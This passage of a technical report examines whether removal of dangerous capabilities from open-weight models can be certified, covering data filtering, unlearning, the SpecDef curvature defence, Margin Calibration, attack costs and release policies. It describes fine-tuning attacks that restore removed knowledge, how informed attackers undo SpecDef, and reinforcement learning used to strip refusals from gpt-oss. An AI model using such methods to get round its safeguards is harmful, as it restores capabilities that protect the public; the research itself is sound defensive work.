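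The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues tried a faster form of the filtered model but not of the unfiltered one. By their own principle, they should attack each model in its fastest reachable form. If the unfiltered model also has a faster form, some of the gap might return.

The choice of optimiser matters too. The experiments used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, and the theory of how rewriting alters training holds exactly only for that method. Adam, which many attackers would use, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and rewriting might affect it less or in a different way. The three runs differed only in the order of the training questions.

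If each question is about 100 tokens long, the models trained on some 117,000 tokens, while the earlier attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million, about 2,600 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also trained on papers instead of exam questions, and tested with the answer options hidden. Rosati and colleagues didn't repeat that attack on a rewritten model. Until someone does, the longer test remains evidence that filtering slows an attacker who trains on papers, at least with the released form of the weights and the settings O'Brien and colleagues chose.

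The result for the slowed unfiltered model is more damaging. That model had been trained on all the dangerous material and gave the same answers as before it was slowed, yet it took 225 updates to reach 60 percent on the training questions, against 150 for the filtered model as released. Its held-out score also finished slightly lower. Anyone who judged the two models by this attack would have concluded that the unfiltered one lacked the knowledge. A developer could easily produce such a result, deliberately or by accident, and an attacker who knew about it could reverse it just as easily. A slow attack on one form of a model is therefore poor evidence that a developer has removed anything.

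Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues more cautiously restrict the finding to these runs and this budget, and present the theorem as a limit on certifying a model by information alone. They write that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack by raising the initial loss or changing how the model responds to training. A guarantee would have to connect those changes to what happens during the attack.

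### What a lower bound would have to limit

Most existing theory about training is meant to show that training works, so its results establish that a method will reach a low loss within some number of steps. Rosati and colleagues prove a result of this kind for models that have lost all information about a task but remain sensitive to training on it. If each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining loss, the attacker is sure to succeed by a certain time. This upper bound on recovery time is useful to an attacker but doesn't certify resistance.

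A certificate has to limit progress instead. In the simplest version, suppose no permitted step can lower the loss by more than p. Then

recovery time ≥ (starting loss − threshold) ÷ p

With a starting loss of 2.0, a threshold of 0.5 and p = 0.001, every attack in the family would need at least 1,500 steps. In the one-number model, the starting loss was ½ and a single step removed all of it, so p was ½ and the bound was one step.

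Finding a small p that holds is the hard part. For gradient descent, the drop in loss from a small step is roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. A proof therefore has to bound the step size and the size of the gradient everywhere the attack could reach, including in every equivalent form of the model. Measurements at release aren't enough, because a network's internal features change as it trains, so a model that responds weakly to the first step may respond strongly to the hundredth.

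So the theorem must specify which attacks it covers. A developer can prove a stronger result by restricting the attacker further, for instance to plain gradient descent with small steps, starting from the published form of the weights. Earlier in 2026, Rosati and colleagues used the same freedom to rewrite weights to build a defence that provably slows some kinds of training. They also proved that an informed attacker can undo this defence by making the model somewhat larger.

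## Methods that provably slow fine-tuning

SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), a defence from Rosati and colleagues, increases the curvature of the loss around the released weights so much that ordinary learning rates overshoot. Karatzikos and colleagues tried the same defence on a genomic model.

### Why sharp curvature limits the learning rate

Take a model with one weight, w, whose best value is zero, and a loss with curvature h:

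loss = ½ × h × w²

The slope is h × w, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new w = (1 − η × h) × w

If the curvature h is 1 and the weight w starts at 1, a learning rate of 0.5 halves w at every step, and a rate of 1 takes it to zero in one step. At a rate of 3, w goes to −2, then 4, then −8, and training diverges. The largest stable rate is 2/h. Nguyen and colleagues prove a more general result for losses whose curvature stays between two positive limits: a step is guaranteed to lower the loss if the rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

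If the curvature h rises to 100, the limit on the learning rate falls to 0.02, and the rate of 0.5 that worked before now multiplies w by −49 each step. But an attacker who notices this can cut the rate to 0.01 and again finish in one step. With a single weight, extra curvature therefore doesn't slow an attacker who adjusts the learning rate.

It does cost something when the same learning rate has to serve a second, flatter direction:

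loss = ½ × (h × w² + v²)

Suppose both weights start at 1 and the attacker uses a rate of 1/h, which fixes w in one step. Each step then shrinks v by only a factor of 1 − 1/h.

| Curvature h | Largest stable rate | Steps until v falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 459 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | About 46,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00000002 | Never, in single precision |

Choosing a rate closer to the limit roughly halves the two middle counts. In the last row, each update to v is 0.00000001. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so it rounds the update away and v never changes.

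The ratio between the two curvatures, here h, is the condition number that Zheng and colleagues use to define immunization.

Rosati and colleagues use standard convergence guarantees to relate curvature to training time. The guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the largest curvature for the best gradient-only method on a convex loss. It grows with the square of that curvature in their formula for ordinary gradient descent on a general smooth loss. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold therefore multiplies the first step count by about 100 and the second by 100 million.

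As with the condition-number bound, both figures are upper limits, so training may succeed sooner. No gradient-only method can do better than the first figure on the hardest convex problems, but a particular model and dataset may not be among the hardest. The proof behind SpecDef therefore guarantees high curvature, which usually slows training, but it doesn't guarantee that training will be slow.

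Nguyen and colleagues come closer to the form a certificate needs by proving a lower bound on the loss that remains after t steps. The bound is the starting loss multiplied by a factor such as (1 − 1/κ)^t, minus a term that adds up the squared gradients along the way. It is higher when the condition number κ is high and the gradients are small. But these gradients depend on the attacker's training run, so a developer can't determine them from the released weights. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and some curvature in every direction, which isn't true of language models.

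### Raising the curvature without changing the answers

Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker before settling on curvature. A developer could try to leave the model in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss where training can get stuck. Such dips are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and training with added noise can escape them. A developer could also move the weights further from those the attacker wants. But pretrained weights start close to good solutions for most tasks, and gradient ascent, which tries to increase the distance, hasn't worked well as a defence.

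Curvature is hard to control directly. The Hessian of an eight-billion-parameter model has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. The main technical result behind SpecDef gets round this by relating curvature to single weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those stretch factors. For a matrix B inside a network,

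largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the parts of the calculation on either side of B, and the cosines measure how closely the main directions of the three align. A developer who multiplies σ₁(B) by 1,000 raises this lower bound on the curvature by the same factor. If the directions barely align, the cosines are near zero and the bound is too low to matter, which is one reason to alter several directions in several layers.

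SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few of a model's weight matrices by a number α, and adds a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the same directions by a factor of α. For example, if α is 10,000, a matrix that stretched some direction by 3 now stretches it by 30,000, and the added layer brings the result back to 3. The model computes the same function as before, apart from rounding error. The change needs no training data, and took under 15 seconds on ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

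The rescaled versions of Pythia-160M in the last section also gave unchanged answers and trained slowly, but a higher learning rate fixed the slow training because the rescaling had slowed every trainable weight by the same factor. SpecDef stretches only some directions, so a learning rate low enough for those directions is too low for the others.

Even with α at one billion, accuracy on four standard general tests, including MMLU, changed by no more than one point, and perplexity changed by only 0.02.

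### What happened to the attacks

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B after ELM, an unlearning method, had lowered its WMDP-bio score to about 20 percent. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They then ran the exam-question attack that had broken TAR and the other defences, at the same five learning rates. In a second test, they fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. The table shows the lowest learning rate, averaged over three runs. Runs ended under the same rules as before, and a doubling of perplexity counted as divergence.

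| Multiplier α | Relearning biology | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 62% after 120 steps | 62% after 293 steps |
| 1,000 | 42% after 176 steps, some runs diverged | 67% after 33 steps, some runs diverged |
| 10,000 | 20% after 13 steps, all diverged | 62% after 13 steps, some runs diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 22% after 10 steps, all diverged | 4% after 10 steps, all diverged |

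With the multiplier α at 10,000, every relearning run diverged at all five rates. For harmful fine-tuning, α had to be one million before every run diverged. At 10,000, some of those runs avoided divergence at four of the five rates.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B without the defence, low-rank fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took 580 steps to reach the target. With the multiplier α set to 1,000, runs ended after about 16 steps with an average score of 67 percent, though at least one diverged. Steeper curvature produces larger gradients, which speed up training if the steps stay just small enough to be stable. At 10,000, all the runs on this model diverged. The theorem doesn't give a safe setting, so a developer has to find one by experiment for each model and kind of attack.

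On the relearning task, Rosati and colleagues tried three optimisers that might be expected to cope better because they estimate curvature as they train. Every Sophia run diverged with α at 1,000, and every AdaHessian run diverged at 10,000. Muon did best, learning faster at 1,000 than it did on the undefended model, and its runs did not all diverge until α reached 100,000. The defence also worked on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from which the developer had erased nudity. After fine-tuning meant to restore it, none of 205 images contained nudity, compared with about 62 for an earlier defence and 119 with no protection.

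In most of these successes, the attacked model crashed rather than recovering slowly. It got worse at ordinary text within about ten steps, and the run stopped there. A crash counts against the attacker, but it doesn't give a recovery cost, because we still don't know what a gentler attack would need. The argument that no gentler attack would work depends on a floor below which learning rates have no effect. Rosati and colleagues put that floor at about 0.000001 for many language models but used 0.0000001 for a smaller one, so the floor also has to be found by experiment.

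### What an informed attacker pays

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own method. They first show that rescaling weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without bound while leaving a network's answers unchanged. The proof assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the network's other components, such as its activation functions, neither stretch their inputs much nor bend sharply. They argue that standard architectures roughly satisfy these assumptions.

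The second theorem concerns an attacker who knows how the defence works. Let M be the largest singular value in any of a network's n weight matrices. For any whole number k, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M without changing the network's answers:

new largest singular value ≤ M^(1/k)

layers added ≤ (k − 1) × n

The enlarged network has at most k times as many layers, so the compute it needs grows linearly with k, while the protection shrinks much faster. If the multiplier M is one million, k = 2 reduces it to 1,000, k = 3 to 100 and k = 6 to 10. A developer who squares the multiplier, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the k that the attacker needs to reduce it to the same level.

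The measurements fit this pattern. On SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, with every layer defended, undoing SpecDef took about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000, six times at one million and ten times at ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. On the larger Llama model, where only one layer was defended, three added layers were enough to undo it even at α = one billion.

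This is far from the cost of learning from scratch. The attack with biology papers by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.055 percent of the compute of pretraining. An attacker who had to run it on a network k times as large would need

cost ratio ≈ 0.00055 × k

At ten times the size, the ratio is about half a percent. A ratio of one would need k to be about 1,800. The SmolLM2 results suggest that training works again once the largest singular value falls to roughly 10, so the developer would have to set it to about 10^1,800. The largest single-precision number is about 3 × 10³⁸, which corresponds to a k of 38 and a ratio of about 2 percent, or perhaps 5 percent counting the layers SpecDef adds. The calculation is rough, but no plausible correction brings the ratio near one.

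A filtered baseline is easier to match. In the invented example earlier in the report, recovery took 500 steps from an unlearned model and 5,000 from a filtered one. If SpecDef made each of the 500 steps take ten times as much compute, recovery would take the same compute from either model, even though the unlearned model still held all its hidden knowledge. The release would then pass because SpecDef obstructs training, and only for as long as that obstruction lasted.

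Even these figures overstate the defence's strength, because the theorem gives an upper bound on the work needed for recovery. It describes how much work guarantees success, and an attacker may succeed with less. Rosati and colleagues consider easier general attacks unlikely, since simple rescaling or rounding left the network numerically unstable. But they concede that SpecDef does not try to hide its added layers, and that someone who recognises them can cancel them. The defence adds almost no work for such an attacker.

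They conclude that any method that works by lengthening training on harmful data has this weakness. This conclusion goes further than the two theorems because it also depends on ruling out bad local minima and distance between weights, which they did from earlier results and practical experience. It does cover the most promising of the three routes.

### Blocking only harmful training

SpecDef slows training on all data, whether harmful or not. Training crashes for someone adapting the model to answer questions about tax law just as it does for someone who wants help with a virus. SpecDef therefore fails the optional trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which requires that honest users can still fine-tune the model. Rosati and colleagues suggest, as future work, a selective version in which the developer would align the stretched directions with the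 harmful data.

The mathematics of Zheng and colleagues shows one obstacle to this. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, the curvature is

θᵀ × K × θ, with K = Xᵀ × X

where θ is the released feature extractor and X holds the attacker's input data. The right answers don't appear in the formula. Two tasks that use the same inputs have the same curvature, and so the same slowdown, however different their purposes. That is awkward for biology, where someone designing a vaccine and someone designing a weapon might train on the same papers. The exact result covers only linear models, but a selective defence for a large network would need some other way to tell such tasks apart.

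Another obstacle is that a developer can measure K only on the harmful examples it has, while the attacker will use others. A guarantee would have to state how many examples the developer needs and how much the attacker's can differ from them before the protection fails. Results from existing defences suggest that this matters in practice. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four immunization methods, including the one based on condition numbers, lost much of their protection when the attacker departed from the set-up the developer had assumed.

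### A cap on how far an attacker can get

Another guarantee concerns how far a limited attack can move the model's answers, and it leaves curvature alone. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measure the gap between the right answer and its strongest rival:

margin = log(probability of the right token) − log(probability of the likeliest wrong token)

The margin is about 1.1 when the right token has a probability of 60 percent and the most likely wrong token has 20 percent, and about −3.9 when those probabilities are 1 and 50 percent. The measure takes the margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, averages these margins over the forget set, and compares the average with that of a reference model trained only on the retained data.

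One study tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3, using the TOFU benchmark's questions about invented authors. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the unlearned model still favoured the forgotten answers by a wider margin than the reference model, which had never read them. The one exception had lost most of its general ability.

Part of the explanation is that many unlearning methods push against a token in proportion to the probability the model still assigns it. The push weakens as that probability falls, until the part of the training that protects other knowledge balances it. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because the balance point stays the same. Yin and colleagues prove that the margin stays above the reference whenever this balance keeps the odds of the right answer above a certain floor. They derive reasons to expect this floor for some of the 14 methods and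 assume it for the others. Direct measurements confirmed the result without that assumption in 34 of the 42 combinations.

Margin Calibration, the proposed remedy, is a short round of extra training after ordinary unlearning. It adds a penalty that continues to lower the margin while it is above the reference, no matter how unlikely the right token has become. A second term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions.

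One theorem shows that this training can't settle at a point well above the reference, assuming that the weights stay within a bounded region, that the gradients of the other training terms are bounded there, and that the new penalty's gradient is larger than all of theirs combined. The theorem covers only the version that uses a reference model trained without the forgotten material. A developer who could afford to train such a model for a large system might release it instead. A second version needs no reference model and achieved similar results in tests.

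A further theorem limits the attacker. It caps how much any fine-tuning attack in a stated class can raise the margin with a given budget, so that

gap after the attack ≤ gap before the attack + largest rise the budget allows

The gap here is the model's margin minus the reference model's. Suppose the gap starts at −30 and no step can raise it by more than 0.1. The attacker then needs at least 300 steps to match the reference model's margin. This lower bound has the form of a certificate, as described in the last section.

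Before the attack, the gap on the 1-billion-parameter model averaged −30.8 after Margin Calibration, which means the odds of the right token against its best rival had fallen by a factor of about 24 trillion relative to the reference. The attacker in the main tests had 20 examples from the forget set and used low-rank fine-tuning. Across the main panel, Margin Calibration lowered the average overlap between the attacked models' answers and the correct text from 0.41 to 0.18, on a scale from zero to one. Results also improved on a set of news articles and on a model from another family. The main drawback was worse performance on the retained material.

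Twenty examples is a small number, and the cap rises with the number of examples until it exceeds any starting distance. Most of the tests used invented facts taught by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than facts from pretraining. The theorem also limits an average margin, so an attack could restore a few important answers while the average stayed low. And a low margin on known questions doesn't show whether someone can use the model to plan an experiment.

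The margin also depends only on the model's outputs, so rewriting the weights in an equivalent form doesn't change it. As the last section showed, no measurement of this kind can certify recovery time by itself. The cap must also depend on how far each training step can move the model, which an attacker may be able to change by rewriting the weights.

A gap of −30.8 is also a strange result for a method meant to resemble forgetting, because a model that had never been trained on the material would have a gap near zero. A model that avoids the right answers so strongly still carries information about them, which tests for whether a text was in the training data can detect. Margin Calibration lowered the raw scores of such tests for 13 of the 14 methods, but it brought them closer to chance for only 6, because the rest overshot. The attacker has a larger gap to close, which can raise the recovery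 cost, but the knowledge is still not absent in Deeb and Roger's sense.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security setting, where somebody is. They claim practical value for SpecDef only in the safety setting.

Harmless data alone can undo some defences, so a hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own records could restore dangerous knowledge without meaning to or noticing. SpecDef would prevent this by making the training run crash. But the hospital then couldn't use the model for its own work unless someone there removed the defence, which would also remove the protection against accidents.

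Margin Calibration might suit the hospital better if it leaves ordinary fine-tuning possible, but its main tests used an attacker who trains on forgotten text, not a user with harmless data. Its bound covers deliberate attackers only if they keep to the permitted methods and the stated budget. A student who runs a standard script on 20 examples may stay within those limits, but a determined attacker can go beyond them by collecting more examples, training for longer or changing the weights first.

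## Whether a removal claim can hold for an open-weight release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can exceed whatever limits its developer assumed, and can take years to do it. Four arguments against removal claims start from this fact: enough training defeats any safeguard, nobody can take a release back, other open models may offer the capability with less effort, and attackers can study a defence before they choose how to attack it.

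### Enough training defeats any safeguard

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. If they are right, it is false to claim that nobody can ever restore a capability to an open-weight model whose architecture can learn it.

This argument does not rule out a claim with a budget, which is only that a certain amount of training will not restore the capability. The difficulty is finding an amount large enough to matter for which the claim is true. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. The results so far support their doubts. Restoring the capability of the largest filtered protein model cost at most $79, and the theorem on SpecDef shows that an informed attacker can undo that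 defence by training a somewhat larger network.

The from-scratch standard also gets harder to meet as pretraining grows. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. O'Brien and colleagues' attack with biology papers used 305 million tokens. To meet the standard, a model like Inkling would have to resist about 150,000 times as much training as that attack used.

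If scarce data turns out to be a better obstacle than compute, a developer might truthfully claim that an attacker would need a large budget to restore a capability in a subject with little public data, even though the training itself takes little compute.

### How long a budget lasts

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". After a new attack, the developer can withdraw the claim but not the released weights, so an attacker budget stated at release has to hold against later prices and methods.

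Two trends determine how fast the price of an attack falls. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that this research group updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Training methods and data improve as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Multiplying the two rates gives the yearly fall in the cost of training, and then

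years a budget lasts = log(recovery cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall)

Suppose the $79 for the protein model is the true recovery cost, and the developer had claimed that $10 is not enough to restore the capability.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall in cost | Time until the $79 attack costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.49-fold | 5.2 years |
| Chips, and compute needed falls twofold | 2.98-fold | 1.9 years |
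| Chips, and compute needed falls tenfold | 14.9-fold | 9 months |
| Chips, and compute needed falls fiftyfold | 74.5-fold | 6 months |

Only the ratio of recovery cost to budget matters here, so an $8,000 attack would fall to $1,000 in about the same time.

For an attack on weights that already exist, the slower rows are probably more accurate. The software estimate describes people who train new models and can change anything about them, while an attacker has to work with the architecture the developer released. In one study that Epoch AI discusses, most of the measured gains came from the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. Neither change would help someone fine-tune a finished model, but better data would, and the post suggests that it accounts for much of the recent progress.

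Even the chip-only row may be wrong in the short run, since rental prices don't have to follow purchase prices. None of the rows accounts for better attacks, which can cut the cost suddenly. For example, a gentler learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR reliable without extra compute, an improvement nobody could have predicted from price trends.

A removal claim can hold for many years against a serious attacker only if restoring the capability costs far more on release day than the attacker can spend. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing. To keep out someone with $1 million for ten years, the recovery cost on release day would have to be $54 million if only chips got cheaper, or $55 billion if the compute needed also halved every year. An attacker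 can always reset the weights and pay for pretraining, so a model that cost less than the required amount to pretrain could not qualify, whatever its developer did to it.

But a claim doesn't have to hold forever, because the release matters only until attackers can get the capability without it, and pretraining gets cheaper too. The software estimate applies in full here, because someone who starts over can use the newest methods. Suppose a model costs $100 million to pretrain. At Epoch AI's best guess, an attacker with $1 million could pretrain an equally capable one after 1.7 years, with an 80 percent range of about one to four years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines Epoch AI's compute figures with a different index of capability and finds a faster rate, at which it would take about a year.

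The best reply to the argument from irreversible release is that the recovery cost only has to stay above the attacker's budget for perhaps a few years, not for as long as copies exist. But when recovery costs $79 and the attacker has $1 million, the protection fails on the day of release.

A cost ratio changes over time differently from a dollar budget. Cheaper chips reduce the recovery cost and the baseline cost by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Better pretraining methods mostly reduce the baseline cost, so the ratio can rise over the years even if the released model doesn't change. A developer who quotes a ratio should therefore specify the date and methods behind the baseline.

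### Cheaper routes through other models

Other free models already contained more biology knowledge than the filtered language model from O'Brien and colleagues. While such models are available, removing the knowledge protects nobody, though a claim to have removed it can still be true. This objection doesn't apply to a release that is more capable than every other open model.

Other open models can also make restoration easier. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An attacker could do the same on a small scale by using an unfiltered open model to write training text for a filtered one. This would make sense if the filtered model reasoned better and lacked only the facts. It would also reduce the cost of collecting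 data, which might otherwise be the largest expense. A recovery cost measured when no other open model contained those facts could therefore fall sharply after another developer released one that did.

### Attackers who know the defence

A developer has to commit to a defence before the release, but outsiders can then study it for as long as they like, and they have broken defences after publication. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning. Other changes, such as pruning parts of the network or merging it with another model, can also weaken a model's safety, but nobody had yet deliberately used them to attack tamper-resistant models.

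An attacker could also copy the model into a new network, which may take less compute than the UNDO experiments suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the early language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT was smaller and far simpler than modern models, so the figure may not apply to them. If it did, a defence that makes the released weights hard to train would force an attacker to use at most a few percent of the compute needed for pretraining.

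A developer can reply by including attacks by informed attackers in the attack family and by inviting outsiders to attack the model before the release. This finds some of the weaknesses while the developer can still fix them, but it can't find all of them, because attackers will have years to work on the released model, compared with weeks for the outsiders.

Knowing the defence helps an attacker less against training-data filtering than against other methods. An attacker who reads the developer's list of blocked terms learns which documents to supply but still has to teach the model what they contain, whereas someone who learns how an unlearning method works may be able to reverse it directly. An informed attacker can still gain some advantage against a filtered model by rewriting its weights into a form that trains faster.

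### Capabilities that are easier and harder to remove

How well a removal claim stands up to these arguments depends on the capability. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it covers an entire scientific or engineering domain than when it targets narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

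A removal claim is most likely to hold when the capability depends on a large body of specialised knowledge. The model can't infer thousands of particular facts, so the attacker has to supply them, which takes both data and training. The claim is stronger if the data is scarce, which is the idea behind controls on pathogen data. A large model also helps, because each training token takes more compute and, in the protein experiments, larger models were further behind after filtering.

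But filtering may work less well on larger models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) raises the possibility that a capable model could use general reasoning to work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters can't settle this. A removal claim would matter most for the most capable models, which may also be the best at working out what was removed.

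Narrow topics are harder to remove because a model can learn much of the same thing from related material. Wei and colleagues found that a simple linear probe could sometimes extract misuse-relevant signals from a biological model's existing representations, and they advise against relying on filtering alone. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about this work, describes harmful knowledge as persisting in the model's hidden layers. "Persisting" may be the wrong word if the filter worked. A model that has learned how proteins behave in general can make useful predictions about a virus it never saw, without having a separate store of viral knowledge that could be removed.

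Refusals are the least favourable case for a removal claim, because a model trained to refuse still has the full capability. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b with a short stage of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed about the same. The released model had scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

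Hacking is unfavourable for a different reason, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and defensive security. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a terminal and a web browser. Its score on professional-level puzzles hardly changed. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach. If general weaknesses like these hold a model back, a developer who fixes them for ordinary users will also make the model better at hacking, and filtering security texts out of the training data would not prevent this.

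Defensive skills may still be separable from offensive ones. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests that skills such as detecting attacks and hardening systems may help defenders more, while exploitation and evasion may help attackers more. The company proposes training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much each side gains. It also warns that any difference in those gains might come from suppression, which an attacker could reverse.

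### What developers test before a release

Developers who have examined fine-tuning attacks before an open release have mostly asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model, and whether that is worse than what people can already download, rather than whether a capability is gone.

OpenAI simulated an attack on gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to play this attacker. For biology, they combined public and internal datasets and trained the model to search the web while it worked. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.

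The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on every internal biology test but one, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, though usually by a small margin. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

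This test comes closer to a stated attacker budget than most published defences do, but it measures how far the attacker gets, not the resources needed to restore something the developer removed. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on that material. They didn't test this attack, which a removal claim would have to survive.

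They tested whether the filtering had an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology-related data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about the same in biology. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, since halving several datasets still leaves much for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues note that published model descriptions often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

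Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests of dangerous capabilities, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models in a study to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company doesn't consider this comparison sufficient on its own, because a model that is no more capable than others could still make a dangerous skill easier to use. It therefore also considered how easy Inkling was to customise and its ability to handle images and audio.

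Each company only had to estimate how capable a strong attack could make its model. It did not have to show that no cheap attack exists, which is the hardest part of a removal claim. The estimates can still be too low, because a better attack might make the model more capable. Such an error matters more the closer the model is to the best already available.

### Attacker budgets in rules and company frameworks

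*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's voluntary guide to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act, comes close to requiring an attacker budget. Its safety and security chapter requires developers who sign up to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. Their tests must draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They must also consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

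The code sets no figure in dollars, FLOP or training steps for any of these duties. It does give figures for attackers where it deals with the theft of model weights, describing outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The duty to guard against theft ends when the developer publishes the weights. A developer may therefore have to plan for a €1 million attacker before release but have no figure for what the same group could spend on fine-tuning afterward.

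The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, recommends fine-tuning a model to find its best performance on dangerous tasks. It also recommends that developers account for any gap between the effort or resources evaluators used and what attackers could apply when interpreting the results. This is sound advice for interpreting a failed attack, but it sets no figure for attackers' effort or resources, so two developers could follow it while assuming very different attackers.

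The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open releases, but doesn't specify how much the simulated attacker should be able to spend. It also states that no current method offers hard guarantees of safety.

Company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for what it costs to restore a capability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that allows them to create known biological threats. The seven-figure budget comes from the gpt-oss study, not from this definition. Özcan and colleagues found large differences between companies' safety practices in 2025 and no common standard for open releases, so one company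 could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Thinking Machines describes its approach as a high-level framework, not a complete release standard. In August 2026 it asked researchers to estimate how safeguards degrade with an attacker's time, data and effort, a relationship it describes as poorly understood. A regulator who set an attacker budget today would not know what level of protection developers can achieve at that budget.

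### Other ways to limit the risk

Several positions are more modest than a claim of removal. The UK AI Security Institute treats filtering as one layer among several, and ranks it as one of the two most important techniques, along with audits by people who have full access to the model. Filtering can be worthwhile as a layer even if it doesn't meet a from-scratch standard. It stops people who only type questions, forces attackers to find data and run a training job, and requires little of the developer. The risk is that policymakers will assume filtering has removed the capability and drop the other layers.

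Controlling access to the model is more reliable against a wide range of attacks. Thinking Machines favours widening access in stages, from a limited group of users through monitored public use and hosted fine-tuning to open weights, but does not promise that every model will be released openly. The company argues that hosted fine-tuning keeps most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. It sells such a service, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is right about removal claims because the provider can revoke access if a claim turns out to be false. Public law also has limited power over published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

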